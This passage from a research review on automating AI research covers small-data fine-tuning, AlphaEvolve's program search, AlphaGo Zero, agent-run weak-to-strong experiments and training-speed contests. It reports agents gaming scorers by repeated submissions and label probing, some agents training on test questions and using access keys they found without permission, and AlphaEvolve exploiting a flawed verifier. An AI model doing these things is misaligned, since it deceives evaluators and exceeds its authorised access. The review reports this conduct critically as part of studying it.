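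This explained why other researchers had found that rewarding answers at random improved Qwen models on MATH500 but not Llama models. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on freshly generated arithmetic, which the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. They also found that the standard chat layout lowered the base model's score considerably, because that layout was absent from its pre-training data. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500 only made up for this drop.

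These results weaken the MATH500 evidence for step 1, including the one-example result, which came from a smaller model in the same family. Training on Wang and colleagues' best single example also raised the score on a test of school science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%, so memorised mathematics can't fully explain the gains.

The s1 and LIMO models also come from the Qwen2.5 family. Muennighoff and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with their tests from the training set, but they could not remove them from Qwen's pre-training. The 2025 AIME is a cleaner test because it took place after Qwen2.5's release. In the s1 team's later comparison, LIMO's score fell from 56.3% on the 2024 exam to 44.6% on the 2025 one, and the original s1 model's fell from 50.0% to 26.7%. The 2025 exam may have been harder, since DeepSeek-R1's score also fell, from 79.8% to 70.0%. LIMO's 44.6% is still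 a strong result on new problems, but the comparison has no score for the base model before fine-tuning, so the gain on this exam is unknown.

### Choosing questions and writing answers

"Human-curated" describes LIMA well, because people wrote almost all its responses and the researchers chose or wrote each part of the dataset. In s1, people did much less. They chose the sources and set the rules for quality, difficulty and variety, while Gemini wrote the reasoning and Anthropic's Claude sorted the questions by subject and judged which ones the smaller models could solve. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the final set were correct, which the researchers accepted because they wanted to teach a way of reasoning.

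A rough comparison using the s1 data suggests that choosing examples well clearly helps, but that the model that writes the reasoning matters at least as much. Choosing the thousand examples by rule instead of at random added 13 points on the 2024 AIME, or four problems. A week after the release, the team kept the same questions and had DeepSeek-R1 write new reasoning for them. The model trained on the new reasoning scored 50.0% on the 2025 exam, up from 26.7%, a gain of seven problems. On the 2024 exam it gained only two.

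This complicates step 2. The set is small, but it depends on a stronger model that can already do the work, and people wrote down little more than a recipe for selecting examples. That recipe is a kind of compact expert knowledge, but about how to train models rather than about mathematics.

### Newer models and agent tasks

Researchers have since tried the same approach on agents, where each training example is a trajectory, the full record of an agent's work on a task. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, used 752 trajectories of agents repairing Python software. A simple statistical model discarded unpromising trajectories, and a language model then picked the useful passages. The table shows the share of real software problems solved on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

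| Model | Before | After ordinary filtering | After careful selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (30 billion weights) | 26.6% | 34.4% | 43.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion) | 42.2% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (230 billion) | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.7 (355 billion) | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.4% |

The two largest models gained about two points. The team does not consider this gain highly significant and suggests that the models were close to the benchmark's limit. GLM-4.7 had much more room to improve in ArkTS, Huawei's language for phone apps, which has few public examples. After training on 924 trajectories, the share of its apps that compiled rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. Knowledge packages helped most with Huawei's chips, also because public examples are scarce. In both cases, the training or notes probably gave the models new knowledge as well as drawing out what they already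 knew.

The best recent comparison with larger sets is in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Training Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 trajectories of command-line work raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 41.6% to 55.8%. Other teams had trained the same model on 32,000 and 327,200 trajectories, and those versions scored 52.8% and 49.4% with the same scaffold. The smallest set gave the highest score, but its trajectories averaged 53 turns, so it held about 150,000 turns in all. Performance was still rising as the set grew from 1,000 trajectories to 2,852, so a few thousand good examples are not necessarily enough.

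People did even less of the work here than in s1. Software agents researched, built, tested and repaired the tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the trajectories. The researchers designed the process and described the 27 working habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, that they wanted the data to show.

Other evidence is mixed. *LIMI* (2025) reports that a model trained on 78 examples scored 73.5% on a set of agent tasks, compared with 45.1% for GLM-4.5. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports that training on 239 examples gave a 47% relative gain on another benchmark. But in *SWE-Master* (2026), a software agent's success rate rose from 6.2% to 57.8% as its training set grew to 60,000 examples, and levelled off only after 48,000. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than quantity,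 and that extra data sometimes hurts.

These findings are compatible. A carefully chosen small set often beats a careless large one, but a larger set chosen with equal care could still add something. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) describes the critics' argument that performance should level off after very little fine-tuning if pre-training had already supplied the ability, yet on many tasks it levels off only after a lot. Step 1 therefore looks right for general reasoning in models with rich pre-training, and weaker for long jobs or unfamiliar tools. Step 2 holds up less well, because only the final set is small, and producing it relied on tens of millions of problems or a stronger model.

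### Why the method does not pass experts by itself

Fine-tuning on written examples rewards the model for making the examples' words more likely. A better answer gets no extra reward, so the training pulls the model towards the source of the examples. The scores are consistent with this, since both models scored below their sources. With extra thinking time, s1 scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, while Gemini, which wrote its examples, scored 60.0%. The version trained on R1's reasoning scored 50.0% on the 2025 exam, while R1 scored 70.0%.

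A student model can come very close to its source in a narrow area. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that a small model trained on data from Anthropic's strongest models matched a frontier model on tests with very long documents. A student might also beat its source's average if it trains only on the source's best work, but selecting that work requires a verifier or a good judge.

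GPQA Diamond is the only test here with an expert score, 69.7%, from people with doctorates in the relevant field. LIMO scored 66.7% and the R1-trained version of s1 at most 63.6%, both well above their base model but below the experts.

Reinforcement learning can train a model without having it imitate a source. Wu and colleagues found that, on the clean arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards improved the model beyond what it could do before. As with the password-locked models, a reliable way to check answers made up for the lack of better examples.

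## Search that starts from a human-written program

Training on written examples makes a model perform more like the people who wrote them. Google DeepMind has avoided that limit in some fields by leaving the model unchanged and using it to search for better programs. A person writes a starting program and a verifier, a language model proposes changes, and the system keeps the programs that score best. The results are the best evidence so far for step 3, because the system's programs are measured against the best human result on record.

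### How the search works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* and tried their system, FunSearch, on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists lie on a line. The aim is to make the collection as large as possible. The card game Set is the version with n = 4. With n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, and far too many possible collections to try them all.

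The researchers wrote a simple program that gives each list a priority, goes through the lists in that order and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. This procedure can only produce valid cap sets, so the verifier just has to count the lists. The model could change only the function that sets the priorities, and the researchers' first version gave every list the same one. The search then ran roughly as follows:

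```
store = [starting program and its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    examples = pick programs from store, favouring high scores
    new = language_model(task, examples)
    if new runs and gives valid output:
        add new and verifier(new) to store
return the best program in store
```

Each request to the model included two earlier programs in order of score, and the model wrote the next one. To keep the search from settling too early on one idea, FunSearch divided its stored programs into separate groups. Every four hours it emptied the worse half of the groups and restarted each from the best program in a surviving group.

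FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, but only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. At that rate, 24 runs give an even chance of at least one success. The calculation is the same as in step 3, except that each attempt here is a long search.

People contributed more to a related result, about how fast the largest cap sets grow as n increases. FunSearch raised the lower bound on this growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of positions alike. They then restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry and reached 2.2202. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came after a person had understood the program.

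AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is the successor to FunSearch. It can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch changed 10 to 20 lines, and it needs thousands of model outputs instead of millions. Users can add equations, papers or advice to the prompt. In most of the mathematical work, the program that AlphaEvolve revises is itself a search program, which receives the best solution so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of attempts that each take little compute.

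AlphaEvolve can also have the model suggest its own instructions, which evolve in a separate store alongside the programs. Performance on matrix multiplication fell when the researchers switched this off. The result gives some support to step 4, and it contrasts with SkillsBench, where agents had no score to test their self-written skills against. But people designed the whole procedure, and unlike some later systems, AlphaEvolve does not revise its own code.

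### Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers. In the usual way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, each of the 16 entries in the result is a sum of four products, which makes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller blocks, so using his method twice, once on the blocks and once within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

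Saving one multiplication matters because the matrix entries can be large blocks. A method that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with R multiplications can multiply two N × N matrices with about N^(log₄ R) multiplications. The exponent is 2.807 for R = 49 and 2.792 for R = 48. For N = 4,096, which can be divided by four six times, the newer method needs (48/49)⁶, or about 88%, as many multiplications.

Such a method multiplies weighted sums of the entries and then combines the products. If a and b are the entries of the two matrices and c the entries of the answer, then

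mᵣ = (Σᵢ uᵣᵢ aᵢ) × (Σⱼ vᵣⱼ bⱼ)  and  cₖ = Σᵣ wₖᵣ mᵣ

where r counts the multiplications and i, j and k each run over 16 entries. The weights u, v and w define the method, and 48 multiplications need 2,304 of them. The method is correct if, for every combination of i, j and k, the sum over r of uᵣᵢ vᵣⱼ wₖᵣ is 1 when the product aᵢbⱼ belongs in cₖ and 0 when it doesn't. That makes 4,096 equations, which a computer can check exactly when the weights are simple fractions.

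Novikov and colleagues supplied:

- a description of the problem
- an ordinary program that starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error in the equations
- a verifier that runs each new program from several random starts, records the fewest multiplications it achieves and how often it does so, and rounds the weights to whole or half numbers so that the check is exact
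- a request, in plain English, for solutions close to such numbers.

AlphaEvolve improved the program through 15 successive changes. These included random noise to help the program explore, a penalty that pulls the weights towards whole and half numbers, and a limit on the weights' size that tightens and loosens in cycles. The improved program then found a way to multiply matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications.

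A later experiment suggests that these changes mattered. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) used a more standard training procedure from random starting weights and found no 48-multiplication method in 400 runs. The comparison is indirect because this procedure was not AlphaEvolve's starting program.

Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, questioned the value of AlphaEvolve's method in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the method's 48 complex multiplications could require up to 144 ordinary ones for matrices of ordinary numbers. Dumas and Pernet (2025) soon removed this objection in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* by transforming the method into one that uses only ordinary fractions.

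The practical benefit is still limited. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations. The school method needs 64 multiplications and 48 additions, which is far fewer operations in total for a single pair of small matrices, so the new method can be faster only when the entries are large blocks. Nobody knows whether 48 is the minimum, since mathematicians have proved only that at least 34 multiplications are necessary.

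### How often the search beat the record

AlphaEvolve's first results covered many matrix sizes and more than 50 other mathematical problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the count for matrices, and Novikov and colleagues give approximate shares for the other problems.

| Problems | Matched the best known result | Beat it | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 sizes of matrix multiplication | 38 (70%) | 14 (26%) | 2 (4%) |
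| More than 50 other problems | about 75% | about 20% | about 5% |

These low failure rates need careful interpretation. In many of the matches, the known result may already have been the best possible. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and advised on how to state them for the system. The figures also count problems rather than runs. Davis pointed out that Google had not published how many attempts it made, how much human time they took, or which problems showed no improvement.

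Some of AlphaEvolve's gains were tiny. It lowered the bound in one problem from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 non-overlapping spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size. The previous record was 592, and the proven upper limit is 868.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave a fuller account of AlphaEvolve in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which describes all 67 problems they tried, including the failures. On one problem with a known answer of about 1.5675, AlphaEvolve got no further than about 1.533, even with hints from the researchers. They judge that it is good at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

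Human records can also be easy to beat because few people have tried. In one problem, the answer was known to lie between 0.88922 and 1, and AlphaEvolve quickly raised the lower bound to 0.8962. Two mathematicians then reached 0.901564 with a different method. When run for longer, AlphaEvolve switched to the same kind of method and raised the bound to 0.961.

The approach doesn't depend on Google's resources. Georgiev and colleagues beat the published record on one of the easier problems using a cheap model that cost a few dollars to run. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

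### What expert advice added

Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They don't quantify this, but on several problems they compared results with and without a particular hint.

One AlphaEvolve experiment concerned Nikodym sets. In a finite plane of q × q points, a set is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim was to make the set as small as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. After the researchers told it that a set leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later matched it. For q = 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^1.5 is about 1.03 million.

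The hint gave a target but no method, so this is close to elicitation in the strict sense. The system could already build much better sets but had not done so before the hint.

AlphaEvolve needed much more help with a second example. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} works for n = 6. The score is the square of the set's size divided by n, about 2.67 here, and lower is better. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers whose differences cover 1 to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat this without advice. After the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, a known construction, it reached 2.6390. The experts supplied a working component, as they did with the scripts in the finance skills, and the system found a better way to use it.

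Sometimes the search revealed experts' mistakes. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, the researchers thought they knew the exact answer and used AlphaEvolve to confirm it. Its results contradicted their answer, which led them to realise that they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. They then used its results to propose two new inequalities, which another mathematician has since proved.

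Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. This suggests that working out what to ask for is often the slow part.

### When the verifier has a flaw

The search optimizes the verifier's score, even where the score is wrong. On the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The verifier estimated the overlap numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a wildly irregular function that exploited the estimate and earned an impossibly high score. In a simplified case, if a verifier evaluates a function at only 1,000 points, a function with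 a tall, thin spike at each of those points will seem much larger than it is.

The researchers say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of equal width, which leave much less room for this trick. They had similar trouble with verifiers that checked a condition such as "never negative" at selected points, and with verifiers that relied on a cheap language model's judgement.

Exact checking is slower, so researchers often save it for the end. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve revised a program that takes about five hours per run and uses slightly inexact computer arithmetic. The researchers then converted the final solution to exact fractions and rounded every remaining quantity in the safe direction, so that rounding errors could not produce a false record.

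A verifier can also be correct but unhelpful. In one problem, the aim is to arrange long cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the touching cylinders gives the right final score but no credit for moving two cylinders closer together. Georgiev and colleagues had more success, and had it faster, with a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

### Savings in Google's own AI work

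Google has also used AlphaEvolve on the software and chips that train its models. One target was a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini language models. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the kernel's tile sizes, and AlphaEvolve revised it, using the kernel's running time on Google's AI chips as the score. Changing the tile sizes can't change the kernel's output, so the verifier only had to measure speed. The researchers tested the revised rule on matrix shapes kept out of the search.

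According to Novikov and colleagues, the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Making a kernel s times as fast cuts training time by f × (1 − 1/s), where f is the kernel's share of that time, which implies that this kernel took up about 5% of training time. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues put the usual engineering effort at several months, though Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts it at weeks.

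This is a small case of an AI system speeding up the training of its own successors. A 100-day training run would finish one day sooner. Engineers had written the kernel, the original rule and the test, and the search would have to find another improvement to save more time.

AlphaEvolve's other early results at Google were similar. It found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. It also removed some unnecessary bits from a chip circuit design, although the standard design tools later caught the same problem independently.

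Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report published in May, says that Google now regularly uses the system to design its next AI chips. In two days, the system also found better rules for managing a cache, a small store of fast memory, which had taken people months. The payments company Klarna, an outside customer, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, though the size of that gain probably depended as much on how well tuned the original was as on the search. The report gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, and Google Cloud repeated the original 1% when it promoted the system to customers.

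### Go with and without human games

AlphaEvolve still needs people to write the first program and often benefits from their advice. DeepMind's work on the board game Go shows that, in the right conditions, a system can do without either. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million recorded positions, then improved by playing against itself.

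Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. According to DeepMind's 2017 paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, it started by playing random moves. Before each move, it used its neural network to look ahead through possible continuations. DeepMind trained the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves this search selected, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

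The researchers also trained the same kind of network on human games. It predicted human experts' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. Learning from human examples led to faster progress at first but a weaker final player, which fits the finding that fine-tuned models tend to perform worse than the source of their examples.

The rules of Go help the system in three ways. They determine the result of every move, so the system can simulate millions of games. They determine the winner, and winning is the whole aim, so a high score can't be misleading. They also let the system play an opponent of exactly its own strength. One side wins even when both play at random, so the system can learn from the first game, and the chance of success described in step 3 does not start at zero.

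Most technical tasks lack at least one of these. A random program almost never multiplies matrices correctly, let alone quickly, which is why FunSearch and AlphaEvolve start from a program that already works. Their verifiers also vary in how much they cover:

| Task | What the verifier measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Who won under the rules | Nothing |
| 4 × 4 matrices | Whether the method satisfies every equation, and its number of multiplications | The cost of the other operations |
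| Finding an extreme function | An estimate from sample points | What happens between the points |
| Gemini's kernel | Running time on real chips | Matrix shapes that users will need later |
| Data-centre scheduling | Results in a simulator of past work | Changes in the work that arrives |

Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that their method works best with a fast verifier, a score that shows partial progress, and a part of the program that the model can improve separately. Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that require manual experiments. An engineer testing a new battery may wait months for each result, and a company choosing which product to build has no agreed way to score its options.

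Only some AI research can be scored quickly and reliably. A program can time a kernel in seconds, but judging a new training method may take a long and expensive run, and a better benchmark score may not mean a better model. A search can beat the best human result only on the parts of the work that someone has defined a score for, and choosing that score takes expertise.

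## Research problems that come with a score

AlphaEvolve revises one program inside a procedure that people fixed in advance. In 2026 several teams gave agents more freedom. The teams supplied a research problem and a way to score answers, and the agents chose ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and interpreted the results. The problems come from AI research, so they test step 3 on the work that step 5 depends on.

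### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem with two language models, one weak and one strong. The weak model labels a set of training examples, many of them incorrectly. The researchers then look for a way to train the strong model on these labels so that it outperforms the weak one.

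Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to agents, partly under an Anthropic fellowship programme. In their main task, each example was a prompt with two replies, and the model had to pick the reply that people preferred. The teacher had 0.5 billion weights and the student had 4 billion, and both came from Alibaba's Qwen family. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which the research group EleutherAI writes as

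PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's own score, "student" is the strong model's score after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the right reply 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student at 64.6% then has a PGR of 0.23, and a student at 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. The training data doesn't mark which labels are wrong, so most of the student's gain over the teacher has to come from what it learned in pre-training, which makes the problem a form of elicitation.

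Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, such as training only on the labels the teacher was confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 an hour.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, relies on the fact that a good judge gives the same verdict whichever reply it reads first. Let p be the probability that the student prefers reply A when A comes first, and q the probability that it prefers reply B when B comes first. Then

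consistency = 1 − |p − (1 − q)|

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, the two verdicts on A are 0.9 and 0.7, and the consistency is 0.8. After an ordinary round of training on the more trustworthy labels, the method uses no further labels. It makes small random changes to the student and favours those that make its verdicts both confident and consistent.

The human baseline is a weak standard. The two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. Wen and colleagues tried limiting submissions, but this stopped the abuses only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

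### Vague directions and detailed ones

The researchers gave every agent ready-made code for training models, the baseline methods, a forum for sharing findings and a shared store for code. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that inspect a model's internal workings.

Another team of nine agents had no starting points and soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this team still reached almost three times the human baseline, which would be a little under 0.69. The team with vague directions therefore scored nearly 0.3 higher, though with only one team in each condition, some of that difference may be luck.

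This supports step 2 better than most of the evidence from skills, because the advice was very short and contained no solution. More detailed guidance made the results worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed order of work, from proposing ideas to running the full experiment, the agents committed to compute-heavy runs before checking the assumptions behind them with small tests. Agents that worked from a large pool of specific ideas, which Claude had written in advance, also made much less progress than agents with vague directions. Claude's self-written skills did badly on SkillsBench too. But the comparisons of guidance come from development runs that the team did not repeat at full scale.

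The forum's contribution is unclear because Wen and colleagues compared three ways of sharing findings but did not include a team that shared nothing. Copying all findings into each agent's workspace worked best. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) offers some related evidence, since in matched comparisons, agents with assigned roles and a shared record of results proposed a broader range of ideas.

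### The methods on new tasks and larger models

The researchers applied the agents' two best methods to judging mathematical solutions and computer code, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened performance on code. This method relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

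The researchers kept these two tasks back because agents that worked on them directly found ways to score well without the teacher. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it. On the code task, agents ran the programs against tests and read off the result. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating, but none of them had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries.

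The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect the gain was small because their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. The trial gives no evidence that an improvement found on a small model carries over to a large one.

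A later study had more success. Anthropic had Claude search for training methods to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each method was scored by how much of the gap to a perfect benchmark result it closed. On deception, Claude agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. But Anthropic says that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so the averages greatly overstate Claude's lead. The 28 people who made proposals across the ten problems had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in the deception run that Anthropic shows.

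In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. In 60 hours it tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The best solution had just over 2,000 training examples. This came closer to production work than the Sonnet 4 trial did, probably in part because the agent could test its ideas on the model it was trying to fix. Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that usually follows.

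### Fine-tuning a small model in ten hours

Developers fine-tune every model they sell, so an agent that could do this well would take over a central part of their work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small pre-trained model, a target test, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. The agent had to find or make its own training data, choose a method and hand in a better model. Each agent has 28 such jobs, one for each pairing of four models with seven tests.

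In one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Google model at writing Python functions. Its first training run used 203,178 examples and timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent then finished a run on 20,000 examples, which raised the model's score from 0% to 28.7%. A final round on 30,000 examples raised it to 37.3%, with 40 minutes of the ten hours left.

The overall score is a weighted average of the seven tests, in which the weight of test i is proportional to

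1 / (official score on i − base score on i)

The official score is that of the versions fine-tuned by the models' own developers, and the base score is that of the models before fine-tuning. A test on which the developers gained little therefore counts for more. Competition mathematics makes up about 23% of the total, while calling software functions, on which the developers gained 83.5 points, makes up only about 7%.

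In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) added scores for newer agents:

| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (March 2026) | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7 |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0 |
| Developers' own fine-tuned versions | 51.1 |

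In March the best agent had closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions. Clark's April figure of 28% is equivalent to closing nearly half the gap. By November GPT-5.6 Sol had closed 66% of it, and GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer had closed 72%. The November list omits some stronger models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the best available agent may do better.

The second row of the table, which matters for step 1, shows that a few worked examples in the prompt bring the base models to 18.1 without any training. Much of what the March agents achieved in ten hours may therefore have been teaching a model the expected form of an answer. The later agents are well beyond that.

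Agents already beat model developers on narrow targets. In March an agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent trained the model for that one test, while Google was building a general assistant. Competition mathematics is much harder to improve quickly. In November the best agents reached about 12%, compared with 29% for the developers' versions.

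Some of the early agents broke the rules. They trained on the test questions, downloaded an already fine-tuned model, or used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. A language model reviewed every run, and flagged runs got the base model's score.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes how several teams have since raised the scores by giving agents a better procedure. GPT-5.4 scored 19.0 in Codex and 26.9 in AutoTrainess, which builds human expertise about training into the agent's tools. In TrainExplorer, a planning agent consults a library drawn from more than 300 research papers before the work starts. Each experiment may include only one change, so that the agents can tell what caused a gain. In a test on one of the four base models, TrainExplorer scored 37.8 with both features, 32.5 without the library and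 34.2 without the single-change rule. These results fit step 2, except that 300 papers are not a small amount of knowledge.

### Races to train a small language model

The remaining contests score how fast a model trains, or how good it gets on a fixed budget. The best known is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) released in March. An agent edits a training program of about 630 lines, trains a small model for five minutes, keeps the change only if the result improved, and repeats. The human doesn't edit the code but writes program.md, a very pure example of a knowledge package, which tells the agent how to do its research.

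In one session that Garry's List reproduces, the agent kept 15 of its 83 experiments. Most of the changes adjusted settings, such as using a smaller batch of text per training step or a longer slowdown at the end. According to a guide by the software company Verdent, Karpathy's own two-day run had 700 experiments, and 20 of them together cut the time needed to match the older model GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

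In June 2026 the company Recursive entered its own research system in a contest of this kind. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the system lowered the best known score from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of text it has not seen. This is equivalent to reaching the old result 1.3 times as fast. The contest was designed for agents, so the previous best may not have been a human result.

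The NanoGPT speedrun has a much longer human history. Contestants race to train a model with 124 million weights on eight H100 chips until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4%. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes. METR splits this 31-fold speed-up into a factor of 6.7 from ideas imported from papers and libraries, 3.0 from adapted ideas and 1.6 from new ones. Agents that mostly reapply known ideas could therefore be very useful, though a third of the later records relied on new ideas.

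METR identified four records that contestants credited jointly to a person and an AI system, and judged the ideas behind all four to be shallow or moderate in depth, much like those behind recent human records. One of the systems found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which every human contestant had missed.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tried a search like AlphaEvolve's on this problem. The model proposed 80 ideas per round, software turned each one into code and ran it, and later rounds combined the successful ideas or looked for different ones. Within ten rounds the search cut training time from the starting program's 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, while the best human entry at the time took 2.1 minutes.

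The same method did better on a problem with less prior work. The model had to improve a reinforcement learning program that teaches a small model mathematics. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford graduate course that had set the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler version of the training rule worked better here, and then tuned its settings. The lead is narrow, and a graduate student's course assignment is a modest standard for expertise.

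### How close agents come to the record

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), by the company Prime Intellect, tested agents on a variant of the speedrun that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's weights. An agent using Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. That agent and a second one using GPT-5.5 had made about 10,000 training runs.

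The agents in that experiment had relied heavily on other contestants' submissions, so Prime Intellect cut off internet access for its August study, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The company ran 18 models on the problem, some for more than a week, starting from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The latest record claim was by then 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap (564 of 690 steps). Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%.

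No agent produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, and that the stronger ones were better experimenters. They repeated borderline tests, went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed old changes that no longer helped. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or counted a crash in their own code as a failure of the idea.

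Fable 5 is far stronger than the models that Si and colleagues used, and it worked on a different version of the contest, so the two results can't show how much agents have improved. They do agree that the accumulated record is the hardest human standard to pass:

| Problem | Human standard | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising a stronger model | Two researchers tuning known methods for a week | 0.23 | 0.97 |
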